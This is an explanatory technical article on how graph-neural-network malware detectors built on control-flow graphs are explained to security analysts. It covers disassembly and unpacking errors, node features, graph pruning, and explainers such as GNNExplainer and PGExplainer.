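# Explaining machine-learning malware detectors on control-flow graphs: what the explanations can and cannot tell a security analyst

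## What is being explained, and the two questions an analyst asks

Malware is software that performs harmful actions on a computer, such as stealing passwords or encrypting files for ransom. Antivirus products traditionally recognised it by comparing a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its bytes, with the hashes of known malware. Malware writers learned to evade this check. *Survey of Malware Analysis through Control Flow Graph using Machine Learning* (Mitra, Torri and Mittal, 2023) describes one later approach, in which researchers extract a program's control-flow graph (CFG), a map of the routes that execution can take through it, and train a model to distinguish malicious programs' graphs from benign ones. Many recent detectors of this kind use a graph neural network (GNN), a neural network that takes graphs as input.

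The detector outputs a verdict and a score, without reasons. An explainer is a separate method that scores the parts of the graph by their importance to that verdict. In 2022, Herath, Wakodikar and colleagues presented *CFGExplainer*, to their knowledge the first explainer made for GNN-based malware classification. They hoped it would help analysts focus on the code that matters. Whether it can depends on whether "matters" refers to the detector's verdict or to the program's behavior, because an explanation may describe one accurately and the other poorly.

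### A program as a graph

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and an executable file usually holds only those instructions. A control-flow graph (CFG) shows the order in which they can run. Each node is a basic block, which is a run of instructions that execution enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom. Each directed edge is a possible transfer of execution from one block to another.

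The invented program below has nine blocks in three regions. Region A is a loop that decodes a hidden internet address, region B is a network call that sends stolen passwords to that address, and region C is startup code.

| Region | Block | What the block does | Where execution can go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | Checks whether any encoded bytes remain | A2 or A3 |
| A | A2 | Decodes one byte | A1 |
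| A | A3 | Returns to the caller | |
| B | B1 | Tries to connect to the decoded address | B2 or B3 |
| B | B2 | Sends the passwords saved in the browser | B3 |
| B | B3 | Returns to the caller | |
| C | C1 | Prepares the program's memory | C2, or C3 on failure |
| C | C2 | Calls A, then calls B | A1, B1, C3 |
| C | C3 | Ends the program | |

The malware's author wrote A and B. The compiler added C, and it adds nearly the same code to every program it builds, including harmless ones. A real program would have a main function between C and the other two. The example treats a call as an ordinary instruction inside its block because execution returns afterwards, but some tools end the block at the call.

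A function call graph is coarser. Its nodes are whole functions and its edges are calls, so this program becomes three nodes, with one edge from C to A and another from C to B. It doesn't show the loop in A. Bilot, El Madhoun and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning* that the function call graph covers the whole program but generally lacks the detail inside each function, so some detectors combine it with CFGs. They define a CFG as a graph of a single function, whereas Herath and colleagues connect the functions in one graph. In their table of connections, 1 means that execution jumps or falls through to the next block, and 2 means that one block calls another. The example follows Herath and colleagues and assumes that the graph is correct. With real files, disassembly errors or packing (compressing or encrypting code so that it appears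 only when the program runs) can leave parts of the graph missing or wrong.

### How a graph neural network reaches a verdict

A neural network takes numbers as input, so each block must first be described by a list of numbers, called its node features. Herath and colleagues used twelve counts per block, including the numbers of call instructions, arithmetic instructions and string constants. Block A2 combines a byte with a constant key, moves to the next byte, subtracts one from the count of bytes left and jumps back to A1. Its list would show four instructions in total, with one jump and no calls. Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025) kept more detail in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*. They encoded every instruction as 438 numbers, combined these encodings within each block, and compressed the result to 64 numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained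 to compress data and then reconstruct it.

Message passing comes next. In each round, or layer, every block's vector is replaced by a mixture of its own and its neighbours'. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of GNN, does this by the rule

$$h_i^{(l)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} \sum_{j} \frac{h_j^{(l-1)}}{\sqrt{d_i\, d_j}}\right)$$

The sum runs over block $i$ and all its neighbours. The vector for block $i$ after round $l$ is $h_i^{(l)}$, and $h_i^{(0)}$ is its original feature list. $d_i$ is the number of neighbours plus one for the block itself, and the square root keeps blocks with many connections from outweighing the others. Training adjusts the weight matrix $W^{(l)}$, which is the same for every block. $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero.

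Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the rule for graphs whose edges have no direction. On that reading A2 has one neighbour, A1, so its $d$ is 2. A1 has three neighbours (A2, A3 and C2), so its $d$ is 4. The first round gives

$$h_{A2}^{(1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(1)}\left(0.5\,h_{A2}^{(0)} + 0.35\,h_{A1}^{(0)}\right)\right)$$

Each additional round brings in blocks one step further away. The second adds A3 and C2, and the third adds C1, C3 and B1. Shokouhinejad and colleagues used three rounds. In a detector like theirs, the decoding block's final vector, called its node embedding, would include information from the startup code and the network call. A high score computed from that embedding may partly reflect nearby blocks.

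Kipf and Welling wanted a label for every node. A malware detector needs one label for the whole file, so it pools the node embeddings, for instance by averaging them, into a single vector $h_G$. A last layer turns this into class probabilities:

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W_c h_G + b_c)$$

$W_c$ and $b_c$ are also learned weights, and softmax converts any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. For the example program, the output might be 0.93 for malicious and 0.07 for benign. A detector that names malware families has one output per family. Herath and colleagues' detector had outputs for eleven families and a benign class.

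Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels on a large set of files. Each label applies to a whole file and doesn't mark which blocks do the harm, so any pattern that separates malicious files from benign ones will lower the network's error. For example, Shokouhinejad and colleagues used 2,146 malicious files from two collections and 510 benign files from a third, and their detector was 94.74% accurate. Calling every file in that set malicious would be about 81% accurate. The remaining gain could come from how the programs behave, or partly from some incidental difference between the collections, and an analyst cannot tell which from the accuracy alone.

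### What an explainer returns

An explainer takes the trained detector and one graph, and scores each node or edge. The highest-scoring part is the explanatory subgraph. CFGExplainer ranks the blocks and builds nested subgraphs containing, for instance, the top 10% of blocks, the top 20% and so on, so that the analyst can choose how much to read. Shokouhinejad and colleagues compared explainers that score edges instead, and coloured the top 5% of edges in their illustration of one malicious program. Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026), in *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks*, aim for finer-grained explanations, using a graph of the program's assembly flow.

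For the example program, an explainer might give A2 a score of 0.81, A1 0.64, B1 0.22 and everything else less than 0.1. The top fifth of the graph is then A1 and A2. The scores don't identify the loop as a decoder or show what it decodes. The explainer also produces a ranking whether the detector's verdict is right or wrong.

The ranking is also specific to one detector. Herath and colleagues point out that two GNN classifiers may give the same program the same verdict while assigning importance to different blocks. Because the program is the same, it cannot account for the difference between the two explanations.

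### What analysts do with unknown programs

Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues interviewed 21 professional analysts from 18 companies in mid-2020 for *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (2021). The most common aim was to extract a sample's malicious behaviour, such as which files it changes or which servers it contacts. Other analysts sorted samples into families, wrote reports for clients or tracked the techniques of particular attackers. Analysts first obtained samples and decided which deserved attention, giving known variants low priority. They then combined static analysis, which examines the code without running it, with dynamic analysis, which runs the sample in a controlled environment and records what happens. Most handled between 5 and 20 samples a week.

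*DeepReflect* (Downing, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) states that finding the key malicious behaviour in an unknown binary by static analysis can take hours. For *What do malware analysts want from academia?* (2024), Botacin surveyed another 21 professionals in early 2023. Ten described their work as mostly manual and eleven as half automated. A frequent complaint was that sandboxes, which run a sample and log its actions, do not show how the malware performed them. A good explanation of a CFG verdict might help fill that gap, since it points at code. Analysts may still recheck it, as one respondent does with automation: "I like automation, but I don't trust it. I recheck everything".

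Those surveys predate a large change in the tools. In August 2025 Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced an AI agent that rebuilds a file's CFG, examines its functions one by one and writes a report with a trail of evidence. Microsoft tested it on nearly 4,000 hard files that its other automated systems had failed to classify. Of the files the agent flagged, 89% were malicious, but it found only about a quarter of the malware. Agents have since become much better at reading binaries. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures for a benchmark of binary challenges, on which GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% on one attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes an open-source project that connects coding agents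 to the standard disassembly tools, so any analyst can get this kind of help.

The analyst still has to check the result. In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) recommends that an agent may plan the work, run the tools and interpret their output, but that the analyst should verify the findings and own the conclusions. This is partly because malice is hard to verify. Microsoft notes that no procedure can automatically confirm a malware classification, and that many behaviours found in software do not clearly mark it as malicious or benign.

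### Which code moved the score, and which code does harm

An analyst can ask which code moved the detector's score. This question is about the trained model, so retraining the detector could change the answer even if the program stays the same. An explanation is faithful if the blocks it highlights are the ones the detector used. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the graph, for instance by deleting the highlighted blocks, and measuring how much the score changes.

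The question of which code does harm is about the program, and its answer does not depend on any detector. Localisation accuracy measures how well the highlighted code matches code that somebody has independently confirmed as malicious. Confirming this takes more than a quick look at the instructions. Zeltser asks whether the evidence for a claim is a string in the file, code capable of the behaviour, or the sample observed doing it. B1 opens a connection, as every software updater does, but the harm in region B lies in what B2 sends and to whom. Region A is harder to label because its loop helps the theft by hiding the address, but an ordinary program could use the same instructions to decode its settings. Whoever labels the code has to decide whether supporting code counts as malicious.

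The two questions are easy to confuse. Herath and colleagues set out to find the nodes that contain malware behaviour, and proposed to do so by ranking nodes by their importance to the classification. This works only if the detector classifies by malicious behaviour. Their main measure is how accurately the detector classifies the selected subgraph on its own, so it provides evidence only about the detector.

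An explanation can succeed or fail on each question separately, so there are four combinations. In the table, B is malicious and C is harmless.

| The detector's score rests on | The explainer highlights | Faithful? | Malicious code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | Yes | Yes |
| C | C | Yes | No |
| C | B | No | Yes |
| A | C | No | No |

If the detector's score depends on B and the explainer highlights B, the analyst can go straight to the code that steals. The analyst also has some reason to expect the detector to catch other programs that steal the same way.

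Suppose that most of the malware in the training data came from one compiler and most of the benign software from another. The startup code in C then predicts the label even though it has nothing to do with malicious behaviour, which makes it a shortcut. An explainer that highlights C describes the detector correctly but doesn't help an analyst find the theft. The explanation is still useful to the people who maintain the detector, because they can use it to anticipate false alarms on harmless programs built with the compiler used for most of the malware.

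If the detector relies on C but the explainer highlights B, perhaps because it tends to highlight blocks with many calls, the mistake is much harder to notice. The analyst reads B, confirms that it steals passwords and writes a correct report on the program. The analyst would then naturally, but wrongly, conclude that the detector has learned to recognise password theft. The attacker might evade the detector by switching compilers.

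If the score depends on A but the explainer highlights C, the analyst reads some startup code, finds nothing wrong and may dismiss a correct alarm. This looks the same as the shortcut case, because the explainer highlights the same blocks in the same program. Careful reading will show that C is harmless, but finding out whether the detector used C requires experiments on the detector.

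## Recovering the graph and checking what the detector can see

An explainer can rank only the blocks in the graph it receives. If region B of the example program is missing from that graph, no explainer will highlight the password theft, however faithful it is to the detector. Similarly, if the node features leave out the names of the functions a block calls, the detector's score cannot depend directly on those names. Each step between the executable file and the detector's input can drop code or properties, so an analyst should check those steps before relying on a ranking.

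### Unpacking

In a packed executable, only a short unpacking routine is readable as instructions, so a CFG built from the file on disk covers little beyond that routine. If the example program were packed, regions A, B and C would be absent from the graph, and an explainer would rank the blocks of the unpacking loop. An unpacker tries to recover the original code first, for instance by emulating the program until it has decompressed itself.

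This step often fails. In 2018 Downing and colleagues gathered benign programs from the download site CNET and malicious ones from VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products. They ran them all through Unipacker, an emulation-based tool that handles most popular packers.

| Stage | Benign files | Malicious files |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 60,261 | 64,245 |
| Unpacker produced a file | 34,929 (58%) | 47,878 (75%) |
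| Left after filtering | 23,307 (39%) | 36,396 (57%) |

The filters removed duplicates, benign files that three or more antivirus products had flagged, and files with no valid start address or an empty import table (the list of library functions the program uses). An empty import table suggested that unpacking had failed even though the tool had produced a file. The last row therefore reflects both unpacking failures and ordinary cleaning, but the middle row alone shows a loss of 42% of the benign files and 25% of the malicious ones. A model trained on the remaining files is trained only on programs that one particular unpacker could handle, so its accuracy may not carry over to the others.

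### From bytes to instructions

A disassembler translates the program's bytes into instructions. On x86 processors, which most Windows PCs use, an instruction can be 1 to 15 bytes long, and nothing in the file marks where each one starts. The bytes B8 01 00 00 00 mean "put the number 1 in register eax". A disassembler that starts one byte late reads them as two additions to memory, and a feature list for the block would then count two arithmetic instructions where there are none. Data stored among the instructions causes the same problem, because its bytes usually decode as valid instructions.

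There are two basic strategies. A linear sweep decodes one instruction after another from the start of the code, and it misreads any data it runs into. Recursive descent starts at the program's entry point and follows jumps and calls, which avoids most data but misses code that it finds no route to. Wijayadi, Yap and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries*, explain that perfect disassembly is intractable, and they define the two ways of falling short. Let $D$ be the set of instructions that a tool reports, each with its address, and $O$ the correct set. The disassembly is sound if $D \subseteq O$, so that nothing in it is wrong, and complete if $D \supseteq O$, so that nothing is missing. Precision and recall measure how close a tool comes to each:

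$$\text{precision} = \frac{|D \cap O|}{|D|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|D \cap O|}{|O|}$$

In *SoK*, Pang, Yu and colleagues measured both on 3,788 Linux and Windows binaries. They compiled the binaries themselves and recorded the correct answers during compilation. The table gives their averages for Windows programs compiled at O2, a common optimisation setting, for the open-source tools Ghidra and angr and the commercial IDA Pro, all in versions from 2020 or earlier. Each cell shows precision and then recall, in per cent.

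| What the tool recovers | Ghidra | angr | IDA Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 99.9 / 92.1 | 98.7 / 99.9 | 99.8 / 99.9 |
| Function starts | 98.5 / 70.0 | 23.2 / 99.1 | 98.9 / 84.0 |
| Edges between blocks within a function | 96.6 / 83.8 | 95.7 / 96.1 | 97.1 / 93.9 |
| Jump tables | 72.9 / 94.6 | 100.0 / 59.7 | 99.9 / 99.9 |

Ghidra missed about one instruction in thirteen on average, and 28% of instructions in its worst file at this setting. Strict recursive descent missed 49.35% of the code on average. The high figures elsewhere depend on heuristics that fill these gaps by guesswork, such as searching for byte patterns that often begin a function.

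All these programs came from ordinary compilers, without obfuscation. Wijayadi and colleagues point out that earlier accuracy studies leave out malware because they need source code, and their own study also concentrates on benign programs. *Disa* (2025), which presents a machine-learning disassembler, likewise uses standard benchmark programs compiled for the purpose. For malware, the figures are best read as a favourable case, because its author can deliberately make disassembly harder. *Disassembling Obfuscated Executables with LLM* (2024) describes how obfuscators insert junk bytes that make the disassembler misread one instruction and those that follow it. An obfuscator can keep these bytes from running by putting them behind an opaque predicate, a condition that always has the same outcome but looks as if it could go either way. The graph can then contain too much code as well as too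 little. In *Targeting Infeasibility Questions on Obfuscated Codes* (2016), an automated analysis of obfuscated functions discarded almost 50% of their instructions as dead or spurious. An explainer run on the original graph could have ranked any of that code highly.

### Function boundaries and missing edges

The weakest result in the table is angr's precision on function starts. More than three quarters of the starts it reported were false, mostly because it scans the gaps left by recursive descent and treats the beginning of each fragment it finds as a new function. This matters most for function call graphs, where each false start becomes a node, but it also matters when an analyst groups highlighted blocks by function. Downing and colleagues found that a signature tool had attributed a call that retrieves a file's size to the wrong function. In the source code, a neighbouring function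 made the call, and they suspected that two disassemblers had placed the function boundary differently.

Edges go missing mainly where the instruction does not state the destination. A program that chooses among many actions, such as a bot acting on numbered commands, may look up the destination in a jump table. If the tool fails to resolve the table, the graph lacks the edge leading to each command's code. Calls through a register or a memory location are even harder to resolve. In these tests, angr resolved 43 such calls, with one target each. Ghidra reported targets for 88,078, but nearly always only one per call.

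Graph recovery can also add false edges. Block C3 in the example ends the program by calling a Windows function that never returns. A tool that does not list this function as non-returning will treat execution as continuing into whatever code comes next in the file. If that code is A1, the graph gains an edge from C3 to A1, and message passing mixes the startup code into the decoder's embedding. On Windows programs at the same setting, angr recognised 41% of non-returning functions and Ghidra under 8%.

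### Static recovery and recovery by execution

Several of the malware studies build their graphs with angr, which offers a static and a dynamic method. The angr documentation page *Control-flow Graph Recovery (CFG)* describes the static method, CFGFast. It starts at the entry point, decodes a block and collects the block's exits. If an exit leads to a constant address, CFGFast adds an edge and queues the destination for analysis. If the exit is a call, CFGFast also treats the destination as the start of a function and analyses the block after the call, assuming that the call returns. If an exit has no constant address, CFGFast tries to resolve the destination in a separate step. By default it also scans the whole code section for anything that looks executable.

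Suppose C2 calls region B through a register. CFGFast would reach C1, C2, C3 and region A by following exits, but it might find B only in the final scan. B's three blocks would then be in the graph but disconnected from the rest of it, because the edge from C2 would be missing. Message passing could not carry information between B and the rest of the program, however many rounds were run.

Graphs recovered this way can be very fragmented. Mohammadian, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Malware Detection through Integrated Graph Reduction and Learning Techniques*, extracted static CFGs from 2,833 Windows programs and obtained 265.97 million blocks in 135.35 million connected components. That is an average of fewer than two blocks per component and about 94,000 blocks per program, though a few huge files may account for much of the second figure. Their detector averages the embeddings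 of all blocks, so a block in a small fragment, which may be data misread as code, has the same weight as a block that steals passwords.

The dynamic method, CFGEmulated, uses symbolic execution, which runs the program with symbols in place of unknown values and uses a constraint solver to determine which branches are possible. The documentation describes it as more accurate in theory but far slower, and typically less complete because its emulation of system calls and hardware is imperfect. It can also represent one block as several nodes, one for each context in which the program calls it. An explainer may then divide the block's importance among these copies, so the analyst has to group them by address.

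The detector in the consistency study by Shokouhinejad and colleagues used graphs of this kind. *A Research and Development Portfolio of GNN Centric Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reports that these graphs take much more computation and memory than static ones, are usually smaller, and generally form a single component. It presents dynamic extraction as a way to capture indirect jumps and code loaded at run time. However, any method that only follows paths from the entry point would be expected to produce a single component. The graphs could be smaller because they exclude data misread as code or because the extraction never reached some of the real code, and the graph alone does not show which.

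An analyst can also run the program on a processor, which symbolic execution does not do, and record every instruction that executes. TraceBin, built by Wijayadi and colleagues, finds disassembly errors this way. An instruction that ran is certainly code, so if the disassembly lacks it, the disassembly is wrong. The record is incomplete, because code triggered by an attacker's command will not run until the command arrives, and some malware is written not to run in a sandbox. It is therefore better for finding gaps in a static graph than for replacing it. The gaps can be serious. Wijayadi and colleagues built trojanised programs in which a disassembly error hid the vulnerability they had inserted. A detector working from that disassembly would have had no node for the hidden code.

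### What the node features keep

Once a block is in the graph, its features determine what the detector can use. Herath and colleagues described each block by twelve numbers:

- numeric constants
- string constants
- transfer instructions
- call instructions
- arithmetic instructions
- compare instructions
- mov instructions, which copy values
- termination instructions
- data declaration instructions
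- total instructions
- offspring, meaning the block's degree in the graph
- instructions in the vertex.

These are counts, so they leave out the order of the instructions, the text of any string and the name of any function called. The two invented blocks below show the effect. The first sends 64 bytes over the network, and the second uses `fwrite`, a standard C function, to print 64 characters on the screen.

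| Block that sends | Block that prints |
|---|---|
| `mov rcx, rsi` (network connection) | `mov rcx, rdi` (text) |
| `mov rdx, rdi` (data) | `mov edx, 1` (bytes per character) |
| `mov r8d, 64` (length) | `mov r8d, 64` (number of characters) |
| `mov r9d, 0` (options) | `mov r9, rsi` (screen output) |
| `call send` | `call fwrite` |

Each block has four mov instructions, one call, two numeric constants and no strings. If they also have the same number of edges, all twelve features are identical. Message passing might still lead the detector to weight the two blocks differently, but only because the blocks around them differ, since nothing in its input identifies `send`.

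Herath and colleagues formed hypotheses about each sample's behaviour partly from the Windows API calls (calls to functions that Windows provides) in the highlighted blocks, such as `CreateThread` and `ReadFile` in a sample of the Ldpinch family. Those names may well describe what the program does, but they come from the disassembly and are not part of the detector's input, so they cannot be the reason for its score.

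Downing and colleagues added the missing information in a coarse form. Their 18 features per block include ten counts of API calls by category: filesystem, registry, network, DLL, object, process, service, synchronisation, system information and time. The other eight cover types of arithmetic and data-transfer instruction, the number of offspring, and betweenness, which measures how often a block lies on the shortest paths between other blocks. The sending block now has one network call and the printing block has none, but sending and receiving still look alike because both are network calls. The categories also depend on the disassembler finding the function's name, and it may not find it if the malware looks up the function's address at run time. Downing and colleagues also trained a classifier for comparison that did not converge on the 18 features, so they gave it a simpler set without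 the API categories.

The learned embeddings of Shokouhinejad and colleagues start from much more detail. They encode each instruction field by field:

| Field | Numbers used |
|---|---|
| Which optional fields are present | 5 |
| Prefix | 9 |
| Opcode (the operation) | 256 |
| ModRM (registers and addressing mode) | 20 |
| SIB (further addressing) | 20 |
| Displacement (an address offset) | 64 |
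| Immediate (a constant) | 64 |
| Total | 438 |

This encoding separates the two example blocks because their registers and constants differ, but it still doesn't contain the name `send`. A compiled call to a library function typically holds an offset to an entry in the program's import table. The same offset can lead to a different function in another program, so a detector cannot learn that a particular number means `send`. An autoencoder then compresses each block's combined encoding to 64 numbers, which loses some detail. It is trained to reconstruct its input, so the details it keeps may not help to identify malware. Mohammadian and colleagues, who used a similar encoding with 406 numbers, trained their autoencoder only on benign programs, so it may be worse at preserving instruction patterns peculiar to malware. After compression, a single feature no longer corresponds to any one property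 of the code, so an analyst would learn little from an explainer that scores features.

For function call graphs, Mohammadian and colleagues used a language model to turn each function's name into 384 numbers. This can preserve the name of an imported function such as `send`, but it ignores the instructions inside the functions. Malware usually has no names for its own functions, so disassemblers supply placeholders made from addresses, such as `sub_414120`, which carry no information about what the code does.

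### Padding, truncation and pruning

Some detectors need every graph to be the same size. Herath and colleagues padded each graph to 7,352 blocks, the size of their largest, with blocks that had zeroed features and no edges. An explainer has to exclude this padding when it calculates a percentage of a graph's blocks, as theirs does. Otherwise the "top 10%" of a 500-block program would be 735 blocks, more than the program contains.

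Truncation removes real code. Downing and colleagues kept the first 20,000 blocks of each program in order of address. This was enough for 95% of their samples, but in the others it removed all the code at higher addresses, regardless of what that code did.

Other researchers shrink the graph before classification to save time and memory. Mohammadian and colleagues compared four ways of doing so:

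| Method | What it removes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Leaf prune | Blocks with at most one edge, in a single pass | 95.4% |
| Comp prune | A chosen share of the connected components, smallest first | 94.2% |
| K-core | Blocks with fewer than *k* neighbours, repeatedly | 88.9% |
| Walk index sparsification | Edges whose less-connected end has the fewest connections | 94.7% |

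The averages cover both CFGs and function call graphs and, for some methods, several settings. All four methods use only the shape of the graph, so pruning can remove important code from the example program. Leaf pruning removes A3, which only returns. If the software ignores the direction of edges and merges the two between A1 and A2, leaf pruning also removes A2, the decoding block, because it then has only one edge. Component pruning is worse if the call to B is unresolved. The graph then has two components, B with three blocks and the rest with six, and removing the smaller half of the components deletes B, which steals the passwords.

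Leaf pruning slightly improved accuracy, which suggests that much of what it removed was noise to the detector. The improvement is not evidence that the malicious code survived, because a detector may be able to classify a file from what remains. Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues list more concise explanations as a benefit of pruning. An explanation of a pruned graph will be easier to read, but this may be partly because pruning removed relevant code that the explanation could have highlighted.

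### Checks before running an explainer

- Look at the unpacked file. It should have a valid start address, a plausible import table and more code than an unpacking routine.
- Use the same disassembler, version and settings as the detector's developers. A different tool can produce an out-of-distribution graph from the same file.
- Compare the block and function counts with those from a second disassembler, and list the functions that angr marks as having unresolved jumps or calls.
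- If the sample runs in a sandbox, record the addresses that execute and look for any that the graph lacks.
- Choose a block whose purpose is already clear, such as one that calls `send`, and find its row in the detector's actual input, after truncation and pruning.
- Compare that row with the row for a harmless block of similar shape. If they match, the detector cannot distinguish the two by their own contents.
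- Keep a table that links every node to its address in the unpacked file, and mark which blocks were padded, duplicated or removed.

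## Running a general-purpose explainer

Once the graph has passed these checks, an analyst can run an explainer on it. The methods described here work on any GNN and use nothing specific to code. They change the graph in different ways, so the analyst learns something different from each.

| Method | What it scores | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Edges | Which few edges are enough to keep the verdict on this program? |
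| PGExplainer | Edges | Which edges would probably be enough, judging from many other programs? |
| SubgraphX | Connected groups of blocks | How much does this group add to the score, on average, when other blocks are present or absent? |
| Saliency | Features or edges | How much would the score move if this input changed very slightly? |
| Guided backpropagation | Features or edges | The same, counting only the routes through the network that push the score up |
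| Integrated gradients | Features or edges | How much of the gap between this program's score and a blank input's score comes from this input? |

Most of these explainers need access to the detector's internals. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and the last three methods use its gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, and PGExplainer also uses its node embeddings. SubgraphX only needs to give the detector graphs and read the scores it returns, so it is the only one an analyst could run on a detector whose weights are secret, if the detector accepts altered graphs.

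### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, define the best explanation as the small subgraph that has the most mutual information with the detector's prediction. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, still describes this as the dominant formulation. The objective is

$$\max_{G_S}\; I(Y; G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S)$$

$I$ is mutual information, $Y$ is the predicted label and $G_S$ is a candidate subgraph, including the features of its nodes. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the detector assigns all the probability to one class and highest when it assigns every class the same probability. The detector is already trained, so $H(Y)$ is fixed, and the best subgraph is the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the predicted label.

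Using this objective directly has two problems. First, the number of possible subgraphs doubles with each edge. The nine-block example has 11 edges and therefore 2,048 possible subgraphs, and a real program has far too many to try. Second, entropy doesn't depend on which class the detector predicts. A subgraph that scores 0.95 for malicious and one that scores 0.95 for benign both have an entropy of 0.20 (using natural logarithms), although only the first supports a malicious verdict.

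GNNExplainer deals with both by learning a mask $M$, which holds one adjustable number per edge. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts each number to a value between 0 and 1, and the detector runs on a graph whose edges are weakened accordingly. With the penalties included, the loss has the form

$$L(M) = -\log P_\Phi(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{j,k} \sigma(M_{jk}) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_{j,k} H(\sigma(M_{jk}))$$

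$A$ is the table of connections, $\odot$ multiplies each of its entries by the matching mask entry, and $P_\Phi(\hat{y} \mid \ldots)$ is the detector's probability for its original verdict $\hat{y}$. The first term is small when the detector still produces that verdict on the weakened graph. The second is the size penalty, which grows with every edge kept, and the third pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. An analyst can also replace $\hat{y}$ with a different label, for instance to find which edges would favour another malware family.

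Ying and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.005, so an edge survives, roughly, only if removing it would add more than 0.005 to the first term. They report training masks on graphs with fewer than 100 nodes. In a program of 20,000 blocks whose detector averages all the embeddings, removing a single edge may never add that much, and the penalty could push the whole mask towards zero. The software would still return a ranking, so the mask values are worth checking as well as their order.

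GNNExplainer runs a separate optimisation for each program, with 100 to 300 passes through the detector and back. Its results vary between runs because implementations usually start the mask from random values. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight explainers on tasks that label single nodes or edges, and concluded that GNNExplainer has to run several times before its scores are reliable. The similarity of its edge scores between runs was 0.96 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. This measure compares scores rather than rankings, and edges with nearly equal scores can swap places, so an analyst should also compare the top-ranked edges from each run.

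An edge can be relevant to the verdict and still get a low mask value, because the loss rewards a small set of edges that is sufficient for the verdict. If the decoding loop and the startup code are each sufficient, the size penalty favours keeping only one, and which one may depend on the random start. The loss also keeps falling as the probability of the verdict approaches 1, so the optimisation may remove benign-looking code and raise the score above its original value. The mask then no longer describes the original score.

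An edge mask also leaves the contents of the blocks in place. In the GCN rule, a block's own features reach its embedding without crossing any edge. If the detector recognises C1 by its instruction counts alone, the mask could give every edge a value near zero without changing the verdict. GNNExplainer can learn a second mask over the features, but it applies the same mask to every block. This mask might show that the number of call instructions mattered, but not in which block.

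The last step turns the mask into a subgraph by keeping the edges with the highest values and deleting the rest. *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* (2026) attributes some of GNNExplainer's uneven results to this step. During optimisation the detector runs on a graph with many half-strength edges, but the final subgraph has only a few edges, all at full strength, so the optimisation may never have tested anything like it. For whole-graph verdicts, the remaining edges may be disconnected, and Ying and colleagues report only the largest connected piece. If the mask keeps three connected edges in region A and one in region B, this rule deletes the edge in B even if it had the highest score.

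### PGExplainer

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, train one small neural network to predict masks for many graphs. For a detector that classifies whole graphs, the network takes the node embeddings at the two ends of an edge, $z_i$ and $z_j$, and returns a single number:

$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}_\Psi([z_i; z_j])$$

$\Psi$ stands for the network's weights, which are the same for every edge in every program. During training, PGExplainer converts $\omega_{ij}$ into a random edge weight:

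$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \epsilon \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1. With $\omega_{ij}=2$ and $\tau=2$, for example, the weight is 0.48 if $\epsilon$ is 0.1, 0.73 if it is 0.5 and 0.89 if it is 0.9. The randomness lets training try many different subgraphs, while the smooth formula still allows gradient descent. The main part of the loss is

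$$\min_\Psi \; -\sum_{i}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{c} P_\Phi(c \mid G^{(i)})\,\log P_\Phi(c \mid \hat{G}^{(i,k)})$$

Here $G^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th training program, $\hat{G}^{(i,k)}$ is its $k$-th random subgraph and $c$ runs over the classes. This sum is lowest when a subgraph reproduces the detector's original probabilities. If the program scored 0.95, a subgraph that scores 0.99 has a slightly higher sum than one that scores 0.95, but a lower GNNExplainer loss. Luo and colleagues add penalties for size and entropy here too, with weights of 0.05 and 1.0.

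PGExplainer has to be trained first, but it then explains each new graph quickly. Each explanation takes time proportional to the graph's number of edges, while GNNExplainer runs a new optimisation for every graph and needs that much time for each step. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) timed both on molecules with about 25 atoms. PGExplainer took 362 seconds to train and then 0.02 seconds per graph, while GNNExplainer took 16.2 seconds per graph. At those speeds, PGExplainer takes less time in total if there are at least 23 graphs to explain. Current hardware is faster and programs are much larger than these molecules, but a team that explains hundreds of files a day would probably still save time with PGExplainer.

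A trained PGExplainer ranks edges directly by $\omega_{ij}$, so it gives the same ranking every time for a given graph, but one trained from a different random start may rank them differently. Luo and colleagues found that the variation between training runs shrank as they trained on more examples.

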